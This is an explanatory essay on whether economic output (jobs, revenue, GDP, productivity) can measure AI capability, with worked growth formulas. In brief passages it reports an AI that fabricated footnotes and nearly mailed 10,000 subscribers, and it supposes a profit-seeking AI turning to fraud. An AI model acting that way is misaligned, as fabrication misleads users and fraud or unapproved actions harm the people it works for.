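# Economic Output as a Measure of AI Capability

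## What it means to judge AI by its economic results

An AI system's capability is what it can do when set up properly, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Researchers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a model that solves 150 of 200 programming problems scores 75%. Economic results are a different kind of evidence. They consist of the paid work that AI systems complete, the revenue of the companies that sell them, the productivity of the firms that use them, and the output of whole countries.

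Economic results are connected to capability, since people don't keep paying for a system that can't do the job. But the connection is loose, and people disagree about whether it is close enough for economic results to serve as a measure of AI capability. Some of that disagreement is only apparent, because the best-known economic measures of AI track quite different things.

### The main proposals

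In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of AI, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. He reasoned that humans hold jobs, so a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do those jobs, and progress should be measured by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces the central passage of his article and his sample of 22 occupations, which includes computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor. The sample came from a US job bank with more than 1,500 entries, according to the lecture slides of Nilsson (2008), *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. A machine that could do 150 of those jobs would score about 10%. Nilsson expected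 colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard, and he answered that humans do all of those jobs, so a human-level machine must be able to do them too.

The name "employment test" is a little misleading, because the result doesn't depend on what happens to employment. Nilsson first required that programs be able to perform the jobs, but *What is AGI?* (2013) points out that he later required only the capability to automate them, whether or not anyone does. The paper was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Part of Nilsson's reason was that many of today's jobs will probably vanish anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

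MIRI also sketched how the test might be run, with a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for machines to take for each one, like the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. This would make the employment test a very large benchmark, and its designers would have to decide what to count. A list of job titles, for example, gives geographers the same weight as retail salespeople. The list also goes out of date. Second Thoughts' essay *Toward Better AI Milestones* warns that job descriptions will shift toward whatever AI can't yet do, so the fraction of jobs AI can do could stay low however much it improves. Freezing the list avoids this, but over time more of the jobs on it will be ones that nobody holds any more.

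Ajeya Cotra's proposal concerns growth rather than jobs. In 2020 Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report forecasting the arrival of "transformative AI". Her colleague Holden Karnofsky had coined the term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) notes that this definition depends on the scale and speed of change, not on any particular technical ability. Cotra quantified the transition using growth rates. By her figures, the world economy grew by roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution and roughly 1% a year after, a tenfold acceleration. It now grows by 2 to 3% a year, so another tenfold acceleration would mean 20 to 30%. An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in about 28 years, and one growing at 20% doubles in less than four.

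In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Cotra said she had in mind systems that would cause this acceleration if their makers sold them in a free market and people used them wherever they were profitable. The makers might instead direct the systems toward military advantage, for example, and then the growth would never fully appear. So by her definition, transformative AI could exist in a year with ordinary growth statistics.

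The condition is easy to lose when people restate the definition. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* gives her definition as AI that drives gross world product (GDP for the whole world) to grow at about 20 to 30% a year. Read literally, that is a different definition, because it requires the growth to happen. The drawback of the conditional version is that nobody can observe how fast the economy would grow if people used a system everywhere it was profitable. Estimating that growth requires an economic model, and people who agree about what the system can do may still disagree about the model.

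Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, would judge AI by economic growth. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Satya Nadella*, that it is "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for AI companies to announce for themselves that they have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks). He said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." GeekWire (2025) reported that he repeated the idea at an investors' meeting the next month, saying AGI will have arrived when the developed world is growing at 10%.

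Nadella's 10% is best read as a rough figure. Within a few sentences he also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation. He suggested that 10% may have been the peak of the Industrial Revolution, which is hard to reconcile with Cotra's estimate that the world economy grew about 1% a year afterwards. He also said that the developed world's growth of about 2% is zero after adjusting for inflation, but the headline growth rates that governments publish are normally adjusted already, including the 2.8% US figure for 2024 that GeekWire set beside his remark. His general point is still clear. Patel put the size of the world economy at about $100 trillion, so 10% growth would add about $10 trillion in a year, which no company could bring about just by announcing it.

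The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* observed that Nadella's view suits Microsoft's interests, because its cloud business depends on ordinary industries adopting AI. It also described a reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that tied the achievement of AGI to $100 billion in profits. That is also an economic measure, but a much lower bar than Nadella's, because a company could earn $100 billion while world growth hardly changed.

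The smallest of the economic tests comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he proposed a "modern Turing test" in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million. According to Fortune (2023), the AI would have to come up with an original product, plan how to sell it online, find manufacturers and list the item for sale. Before the book appeared, Suleyman predicted that AI would create and sell products on its own within two years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*. By January 2026 he was running Microsoft's AI division and still described the test as the next big milestone to watch for, and had added the word "legally" to it (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*).

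That word answers part of an objection in *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that reviews nine definitions of AGI and related ideas. They liked that Suleyman's test involves a long, complicated task in the open world. But they pointed out that a system whose only target is profit may pursue it in ways its makers never wanted. Fraud, for example, could produce the tenfold return.

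Luck also affects the result. A mediocre seller sometimes hits on a product that takes off, and a good one often fails, so a single run doesn't show much, and a hundred runs would tie up $10 million. The test also gets harder over time. Second Thoughts argues that openings of this kind disappear once AI can exploit them, because competitors with the same AI rush in. A system might pass in the year of its release and fail three years later with the same abilities.

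### What AI could produce and what it does produce

Nilsson and Cotra both judge AI by what it could produce, while Nadella judges it by what it actually produces. Suleyman's test falls between the two because it involves real money but requires someone to arrange a trial. It also covers one system in one venture, not a whole economy.

Suppose that a company builds a system that can keep the books of any small business at a tenth of the present cost, and that regulators forbid its use for five years. Nilsson's fraction rises as soon as the system works, and Cotra's hypothetical growth rate rises a little too. Nadella's growth rate doesn't change until the ban ends, and probably not for some time after that, because businesses then have to learn about the system, come to trust it and reorganize their offices around it. Nadella acknowledged this difficulty when Patel asked how fast companies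 would adopt working AI agents, calling it a real challenge and saying that the real issue was "change management or process change". Growth can also mislead in the other direction, because an economy can grow fast without AI. China's grew at around 10% a year for long stretches without any help from AI, which is presumably a good reason to say "the developed world", as Nadella did the second time.

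Morris and colleagues argue for judging AI by its potential. One of their six principles for defining AGI is that demonstrating that a system can do the required tasks should be enough, because requiring deployment brings in legal, social and ethical obstacles unrelated to what the system can do. They apply this principle to OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They credit the definition with making economic value a possible yardstick, but worry that it implies someone must deploy the system for that value to appear, and that some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, have no well-defined price. The worry about deployment seems to me to misread the charter, whose standard is outperforming humans, not replacing them. It does fully apply to anyone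 who, like Nadella, waits for economic growth as the test.

 

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses economic growth for a different purpose, to define how fast an AI takeoff is. He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

### The basic measures

Real GDP is the value of all final goods and services a country produces in a period, adjusted for price changes. A country that produces only bread might sell 100 loaves at $2 each one year, for $200, and 105 loaves at $2.20 the next, for $231. Spending on bread would rise by 15.5%, mostly because of the higher price. Real GDP would rise by 5%, the increase in the number of loaves.

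Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If the bakers worked 50 hours in both years, their productivity rose 5%, from 2 loaves an hour to 2.1. If they had worked 52.5 hours to bake the 105 loaves, real GDP would have risen by the same amount, but labour productivity would not have changed.

Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output relative to labour and capital combined. It is the part of growth that more inputs do not explain, and economists commonly work it out as a remainder:

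TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in hours)

If capital's share is one third and the bakers worked the same hours as before with 9% more ovens, the ovens account for 3 percentage points of the 5% growth, which leaves 2 points for TFP. The distinction matters for AI because data centres are capital. A country can raise its output per hour by buying a lot of computing equipment, and TFP is meant to separate the effect of that spending from that of getting more out of the same resources.

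A leading indicator moves before the change one wants to detect, and a lagging indicator moves after it. If builders take out fewer permits in March and start to lay off workers in September, permits lead the layoffs by six months. If the unemployment rate starts to rise in November, it lags the layoffs by two months. GDP is a lagging indicator of AI capability and benchmarks are an earlier one, which is part of OpenAI's case for GDPval, its benchmark of paid tasks. Second Thoughts says job losses will also lag in many occupations, because regulation and general friction delay the use of AI even where it is capable. The essay adds that there will be flukes in the opposite direction, where employers adopt AI before it is ready.

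### From a better model to higher national output

Between a gain in capability and a gain in GDP there is a chain of events, and a different indicator reads each link.

| What happens | Where it shows |
|---|---|
| A model improves | Benchmarks |
| People use it | Usage figures and AI companies' revenue |
| Tasks get faster | Workplace trials |
| Firms produce more | Company accounts |
| National output rises | GDP and productivity statistics |

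A hypothetical new model raises the best score on a benchmark of legal questions from 70% to 90%. A law firm buys 50 subscriptions, which increases the vendor's revenue that month. In a trial, the firm's lawyers review a contract in three hours instead of five. If the firm then takes on more contracts, its sales rise and so, by a tiny amount, does real GDP. If it reviews the same number of contracts and sends its lawyers home early, output stays the same while hours fall, so labour productivity rises but GDP doesn't. If the lawyers spend the two saved hours in meetings, neither changes, even though the model is equally capable in all three cases.

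Nadella talks about 10% growth, but he told Patel that he also watches Microsoft's inference revenue, the money customers pay to run models, to check how much computing capacity to build. Revenue figures arrive quickly and show that customers found the system worth paying for, but they don't show whether it helped those customers produce more. GDP covers everything the customers produced, but a disappointing figure could reflect a failure at any step between the model and economic output: the models may be weak, firms may not have bought them, or lawyers may spend the time they save in meetings.

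## Why paid work is a hard test to fake, and what passing or failing it shows

GDP is a slow and imprecise measure of what an AI model can do, but it's worth using because it's hard to fake. An AI company chooses which benchmark scores to publish, and it can tune a model to the kind of question a benchmark contains. It has much less control over whether thousands of other firms keep paying for the model and get something useful out of it.

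### The buyer pays for bad work

A buyer loses money if an AI's answers turn out to be useless in practice, but the people who score a benchmark don't. If a firm pays $1,000 for a market report and half the figures are wrong, it loses the $1,000 and whatever it risked by relying on the report. A good demonstration may be enough to sell the first report, but by the tenth purchase the firm has seen nine reports, so that purchase is stronger evidence that the work is useful.

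Many customers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, come back. The company filed a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, and according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), for every $100 that customers spent on Claude a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, including those who cut back or left. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, adds that many customers have no long-term contract and could cancel at any time. Many also pay for the amount of text the model reads and writes, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains, so the charges stop when they stop using it.

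The $900 figure is less impressive than it looks because it measures spending, not the number of customers. It would be the same if ten customers had spent $10 each, nine had left, and the tenth now spent $900. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers brought in roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But the growth clearly extends beyond five firms, since the number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year to Anthropic rose from about 950 to about 11,900.

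A seller can also get repeat business by charging less than the work costs. Suppose an AI company spends $10 to draft a contract and charges $2 for it. A customer who comes back every week has shown only that the draft is worth at least $2, and may stop buying when the price goes up. Anthropic seemed to be in roughly this position in the first half of 2025, when its computing costs were 201% of its revenue, though a year later they were 55%.

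But much of that computing went into training and research rather than serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) separated the two and estimated that Anthropic kept 12% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2025, and 85% in the first half of 2026. After marketing and partner fees were also subtracted, the shares were 2% and 66%. So in 2025 customers barely covered the cost of their own use, and a modest price rise might have shown how many of them valued it. By 2026 they were paying several times that cost. Selling below cost can't explain the 2026 sales, though some customers may be spending money that originally came from AI investors.

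### Real work comes with things missing

Second Thoughts argues that when people replace a real job with a test that is easier to mark, the test is usually easier for AI too. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, passed the bar exam without the memory or reliable reasoning that a practising lawyer needs. The exam booklet also contains everything the candidate has to know about the case, whereas a good lawyer has to notice when a client has left out the one fact that matters, and ask about it.

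A writer at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tried three tasks from the writer's own job on AI systems. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the results:

- One system had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model. It produced a working site, but many of the model's predictions came out very different from the originals.
- Another drafted an article from survey data. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the writer still preferred to start again from scratch.
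- A third had to copy a finished article into a newsletter. It copied the main text and made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

These systems date from around the start of 2026, and newer ones may well do better. But benchmarks can easily miss failures of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already matched human experts on the paid tasks in GDPval. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They concluded that progress on these benchmarks should go along with real usefulness, but warned that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do a whole job.

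Paid work also exposes an AI to people who want it to fail. Second Thoughts suggests watching for businesses that let an AI decide on refunds with no more supervision than a human employee gets. Some customers will try to trick it. In the essay's hypothetical example, a customer claims to be a wizard whose spell obliges the AI to pay. A business that leaves the system in charge for a year has presumably found that such tricks don't cost it much.

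Paid work is a good test only if the buyer can tell good work from bad. People have paid astrologers for centuries, but that isn't evidence that astrologers can predict anything. Similarly, someone who pays $20 a month for a flattering chatbot may be satisfied, but the subscription shows only that the chatbot keeps them interested. People also pay for novelty. In 1984 a publisher brought out *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book by a program called Racter. Second Thoughts suggests that the book probably would not have been published if a person had written it.

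A company may also renew 500 AI subscriptions out of habit, without checking what anyone does with them. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* advises finance chiefs to look beyond subscriptions, active users and renewals to the work the AI accomplishes, and to include repeated attempts and human review in its cost. The advice is sensible, but OpenAI sells expensive models and benefits if customers believe that cheap ones need more attempts. Payment is better evidence of capability for a product like software, which the buyer can run to see whether it works.

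### The whole economy sits the test

National output covers surgery, freight, insurance, haircuts and everything else that people pay for, whereas a benchmark of 500 questions covers only what its designers thought of. No AI company can prepare a model specially for all of national output. The drawback is that national output also includes the money people spend on building AI.

Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the models that run in it are useful. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that without data centres and similar technology investment, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. His calculation is based on what companies spent on equipment and software, so it doesn't show that AI was already doing much of the country's work.

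It also exaggerates how much the spending added to GDP, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so statisticians subtract imports. Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gave ColoradoBiz an example: if a US store buys a sofa from China for $500 and sells it for $1,000, US GDP mostly records the $500 difference.

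Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, accounted for imports using the large economic model that the Federal Reserve uses for forecasting. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. He assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP for domestic producers, and the model also put the total effect at about 0.3%. Adding the boom in AI-related shares, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, raised the effect to about 0.6%. Furman deliberately left out any productivity gain from using AI, so all of the 0.6% could have appeared even if the models had done no useful work, as long as investors kept believing in them.

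Estimates of AI's contribution to GDP growth in single quarters vary a lot. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), Federal Reserve economists credited AI spending with about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annual growth rate in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for imported computers and parts. For the third quarter, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that AI-related investment and AI-related imports roughly cancelled out. The two calculations cover different kinds of spending, but neither measures how well AI works. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, distinguish the investment boom, which already affects GDP, from AI's effect on productivity, which economists are still debating.

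Even the statistics can change when the economy has not. In November 2026 the US government raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Reuters' *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) attributed the strong quarter to consumer spending and business investment in AI. But much of the upward revision to investment was in software, and it came mainly from new data on software prices, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026).

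### No answer key and no top mark

Benchmark questions can leak into a model's training data, and a model that answers all of them correctly can't score any higher. Next year's paid work doesn't exist yet, so nobody can train a model on the answers. Paid work also has no maximum score, since a firm that finds AI useful can always buy more of it.

A measure with no maximum can also keep rising while capability stays the same, because an old model can become cheaper. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient each year. If prices fall at the same rate, a task that costs $9 now will cost $3 in a year and $1 in two years. A buyer who values the task at $2 won't pay for it until the second year. Output then rises, although the AI can do nothing it couldn't do before.

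AI models usually get cheaper and more capable at the same time, which makes the two kinds of progress hard to separate. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware. If sales jump after such a release, customers may be responding to the lower price, the better model or both.

Because paid work has no fixed set of questions, it's also hard to compare one year with another. Second Thoughts considers scoring AI on open-source software projects' public lists of bugs and requested improvements, but these lists would shift toward what AI can't do, just as job descriptions would. David Glazer, who commented on the essay, proposed instead counting the share of *completed* items that AI had dealt with. This avoids the problem, but it records what all the available AI tools have done together, and it can't test a new model.

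### What economic output measures

Many things have to go right before an AI system's capability leads to a sale. Suppose a small business needs a tax return. A human accountant charges $300. An AI system charges $20, and the owner spends $60 worth of time checking the result. A 5% chance of missing a mistake that costs $2,000 adds $100 on average. The total is $180, so the owner buys from the AI company.

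The owner would go back to the accountant after any one of these changes:

| What changes | Cost of using the AI |
|---|---|
| The AI company raises its price to $150 | $310 |
| The records need $150 worth of retyping before the AI can read them | $330 |
| The owner thinks the chance of a costly mistake is 15% | $380 |
| The law requires an accountant to prepare the return | Not allowed |

An AI that is good at tax returns may still fail to sell, because economic output measures capability combined with price, fit with the customer's way of working, trust and legal permission. A sale to a careful buyer is evidence that all of these were good enough. When there's no sale, at least one of them wasn't, but it could be any of them.

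### A surge tells more than its absence

The same difference between success and failure applies to a whole economy, and a little probability theory shows how large it is. Take the claim that AI can do half of all remote work, meaning work that people can do entirely from a computer. To judge how much some observation supports the claim, compare how likely the observation would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and it gives the new odds on the claim:

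new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the probability of a productivity surge within three years is 0.20 if AI can do half of remote work and 0.02 if it can't. The first number is low because firms may need more than three years to buy the systems and reorganize around them. If the surge comes, the likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.02 = 10. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.98, or about 0.8. Someone who began 50% confident that AI can do half of remote work would rise to 91% after a surge, but fall only to 45% without one.

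Over fifteen years, firms have time to adapt. Suppose the probabilities of a surge are now 0.80 and 0.05. A surge multiplies the odds by 16, and its absence multiplies them by 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.2.

| Illustrative case | Surge multiplies odds by | No surge multiplies odds by | 50% becomes, with a surge | 50% becomes, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 10 | 0.8 | 91% | 45% |
| Fifteen years | 16 | 0.2 | 94% | 17% |

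The three-year result is weak evidence whatever the value of the 0.02. If there is an 80% chance of seeing no surge in three years even when the claim is true, then seeing none can cut the odds that the claim is true by at most a fifth, however rare surges are when it is false.

The strength of a surge as evidence depends on the 0.02 probability that other causes would produce one, and that number may be too low. Carollo and colleagues note that US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but that most of the change seems to have begun before the current AI systems. If the probability were 0.10, a surge would only double the odds. Where the surge happened would then matter a great deal, because a jump in the industries that use AI most would be much harder to attribute to something else.

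Another problem with waiting fifteen years is that AI will change in the meantime. A claim about what AI can do in 2026 could be false, and systems built in 2035 could still cause a surge in 2040. If this possibility raised the 0.05 to 0.40, a surge would multiply the odds on the original claim by only 2. The absence of a surge would still multiply them by about 0.3, so after a long wait it could be the more informative result.

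Twelve quarters of GDP figures without a surge count as a single three-year wait, so they multiply the odds of the claim by about 0.8 only once. That takes someone from 50% to about 45%. Applying the factor every quarter would wrongly take them to about 8%.

Epoch AI's article has a similar problem. It treats AI's small economic effect as a sign that GDPval doesn't reflect real work well. But the article appeared in February 2026, very soon after the models that did best on GDPval, when the effect would have been small even if the benchmark were perfect. The made-up footnotes are better evidence, because people could see them without waiting for firms to reorganize.

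## Why a large gain in capability can add little to measured output

Suppose a bakery spends $1,000 a week, including $50 on bookkeeping. If an AI system does the books for $40, the bakery's costs fall by 1%, and if it does them for free, they fall by 5%. Better bookkeeping can't cut costs any further, because the other $950 goes on flour, rent, ovens and bakers.

A whole economy has the same kind of limit, which would remain even if every firm adopted AI immediately. Delay is a separate problem. In the productivity J-curve, for example, measured productivity dips while firms invest in reorganisation and rises when that investment produces returns. The calculations here concern the size of the eventual gain.

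### The task formula

For small changes, economists can estimate the gain in total factor productivity by multiplying two numbers:

TFP gain ≈ share of output in the affected tasks × average cost saving

If AI helps with tasks that make up 4.6% of output and cuts their cost by 14% on average, total factor productivity rises by 0.046 × 0.14, or about 0.64%. Spread over ten years, that adds about 0.06 percentage points to growth each year.

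Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, forecast a gain of about this size in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives his result as less than 0.1 percentage points of TFP growth a year over the next decade. TFP growth in US private business averaged 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, so the addition would be hard to see. The paper also cites a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade.

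It's easy to see from the formula which input has to change to get from under 1% to 7%:

| Share of output affected | Average cost saving | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14% | 0.6% |
| 4.6% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 4.6% | 100% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 35% | 7% |
| 50% | 14% | 7% |

Under this formula, the gain can't exceed the affected tasks' share of output, even if AI does those tasks for free. If the share is 4.6%, the gain is at most 4.6%. Anyone who uses the formula and expects a gain of 7% must think that AI will affect tasks worth at least 7% of output, and in practice a good deal more, since few tasks become free.

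In a ten-year forecast, that share depends on adoption as well as capability, because a task counts only if firms will hand it to AI within the ten years. An economist could think the models are very capable and still choose a share of 5%, so a low forecast isn't evidence that AI is weak. The formula also covers only savings on work that people already do. If an AI designs a drug that nobody could have designed before, the forecaster has to add the drug's value separately.

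### Weak links

The task formula becomes inaccurate when costs fall a lot, because firms then change how they produce things. How much they gain depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5 and a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, firms increase their relative use of it by about 5%. If σ is zero, firms must use tasks in fixed proportions, just as a carmaker needs one engine for every four wheels even if the wheels are free.

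The standard way to combine tasks with a constant elasticity is:

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and αᵢ is the weight of that task. The formula is simpler than it looks. With σ = 0.5 and two equally important tasks, it becomes:

Y = 1 / (0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂)

One unit of each task gives an output of 1. If the second task stays at one unit, raising the first to ten units gives an output of about 1.82, and raising it to a million still gives slightly less than 2. The second task is a weak link, a task that stays slow or expensive and so limits total output however much the others improve. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) connects this to Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of 1993. The theory is named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger,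 which would have been lost even if every other part had been perfect.

The bakery calculation also applies to an economy in which AI can do tasks that account for 5% of costs, if there is no substitution between tasks. When these tasks become ten times cheaper, something that cost $100 to make, including $5 for the tasks, costs $95.50. The same $100 then buys 100/95.5 times as much, a gain of 4.7%. If the tasks become free, it buys 100/95 times as much, a gain of 5.3%.

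With some substitution, firms can also use more of the cheap task to save on expensive ones. The bakery might forecast demand for every loaf every hour and throw away less bread. If s is the tasks' original share of costs and p is their new cost as a fraction of the old one, output is multiplied by:

(1 − s + s × p^(1 − σ))^(−1/(1 − σ))

| New cost of the tasks | Gain in output, σ = 0 | Gain in output, σ = 0.5 |
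|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| A tenth | 4.7% | 7.2% |
| A hundredth | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| Nothing | 5.3% | 10.8% |

Output is only slightly higher with a perfect AI system than with a very good one. If tasks are combined in fixed proportions, making the automated tasks free rather than a tenth of their old cost adds 0.6% to output. Over a decade that is 0.06 percentage points a year, whereas the US government's revision of November 2026 changed growth in a single quarter by 0.9 points. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the difference is 3.6 points, but going from a hundredth of the old cost to zero still adds only about 1%.

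### What Jones and Tonetti calculate

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford used a weak-links model to estimate how extreme automation would affect GDP. In one thought experiment, machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. GDP is then multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of US GDP. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work with infinite productivity. They take this work to be half of labour's income, and so a third of GDP. With σ = 0.3, they put the gain at 18%, though their formula gives 19%, which is about as much as nine years of growth at 2%.

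This may be too pessimistic, because "everything else stays as it was" is a strong assumption. People who no longer have to do cognitive work could do something else. If everyone and everything freed by AI moved to the remaining tasks and was just as useful there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ) and the gains would be much larger:

| Share of GDP that becomes free (σ = 0.3) | Other tasks unchanged | Freed resources move to other tasks |
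|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| One third | 19% | 78% |
| One half | 35% | 169% |

The real outcome presumably falls between the two columns. Not all accountants can become good electricians, certainly not by next year, but some would very likely find other useful work.

The elasticity, σ, matters just as much. If AI makes a third of GDP free and nothing else changes, the gain is 14% with σ = 0.25, 50% with σ = 0.5 and 238% with σ = 0.75. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in a January draft, 0.3 in March and 0.2 by July. Those changes reduce the gain from automating that third of GDP from 50% to 19% and then to 11%. Conversable Economist, written by the managing editor of the journal that published a related essay by Jones, reports a gain of 19% for AI that replaces 50% of inputs, which matches the formula with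 σ = 0.2.

Decent evidence suggests the elasticity is below 1. Most estimates of how easily capital and labour replace each other fall between about 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that substitution between individual tasks must be harder still. They also note that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its falling price should have raised that share instead of lowering it.

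Past automation also suggests that output grows more when machines take over new tasks than when they get better at tasks they already do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023 if machines had kept improving at the tasks automated by 1950 but had taken over no new ones. So an AI that goes from good to superb at the same tasks may add much less to output than one that becomes passable at many new ones, even though a benchmark of the original tasks could easily rank the first AI higher.

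The estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's ratings of automation. To estimate the share of tasks machines performed in each period, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in an industry and rate how automated each one was. For private business, the share rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, their lower bound on how much faster productivity grew for machines than for workers drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

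### Slow growth, then very fast growth

Jones and Tonetti also simulated the future. In their model, automation helps people find new ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation, so growth speeds up. They ran it at two speeds, and the March version gives these results:

| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve as fast as computers did |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, close to 10% by 2040 |
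| Level of income | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The model stops being a sensible description of the world when income becomes infinite, but the result shows where the equations lead. The fast case starts with growth of 4.2% a year, well above the 2.8% the US recorded in 2024, so it doesn't describe the economy so far.

The slow case has been fairly stable across versions of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). Income in 2060 was 19% above trend in the January version and 13% above in the March version. Slides for a May talk of the same title show 15% at what seems to be the same point. The fast case has become faster, reaching 13% growth by 2040 in Bayesian Investor's account of a later version.

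Jones and Tonetti tried three endings for the slow case: machines eventually do every task, machines never do the last 3%, or the share left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth explodes in the first ending and falls towards 0.5% a year in the second. But the three growth paths look the same for the first 75 years, so someone in 2070 couldn't tell from GDP figures alone which of these economies they lived in.

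Most of the gain in output comes only as the last few percent of GDP become free. With σ = 0.3, making half of GDP free adds 35% if nothing else changes. Making 95% free multiplies GDP by 3.6, making 99% free multiplies it by 7.2, and the multiple grows without limit as the share approaches 100%. Jones makes a similar point in the abstract of the essay, writing that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. Jones gives the example of computers, which can invert a matrix extremely quickly but still need a person to decide which matrix to invert.

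The blog Bayesian Investor accepts the model but disputes the timetable. Its author expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because robots that can do general work as well as a typical human will arrive around 2030. After that, the author expects growth to be limited by weak links such as energy, and no longer by the difficulty of replacing human labour. The author also objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

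This is a good objection if the robots arrive. Both sides agree about what would happen then, since Jones and Tonetti's own equations give explosive growth once machines can do everything. But the case for 2030 is mostly an extrapolation from software. The post cites the increasing length of the tasks that AI can complete on a computer, and asserts without argument that the trend will extend to physical work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may do for several more decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Progress on computer tasks is some evidence about when AI could do the rewiring, but rather little about when it could care for the patient.

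### New goods can lower growth

So far, every calculation has taken real GDP to be a sound measure of how much an economy produces. Philip Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks that this is a mistake when technology changes a lot. His argument in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) starts from how statisticians calculate growth. Leaving aside saving, government and trade, real growth is the average growth of all the goods that people consume, weighted by how much they spend on each:

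growth = Σ (good's share of spending × growth in its quantity)

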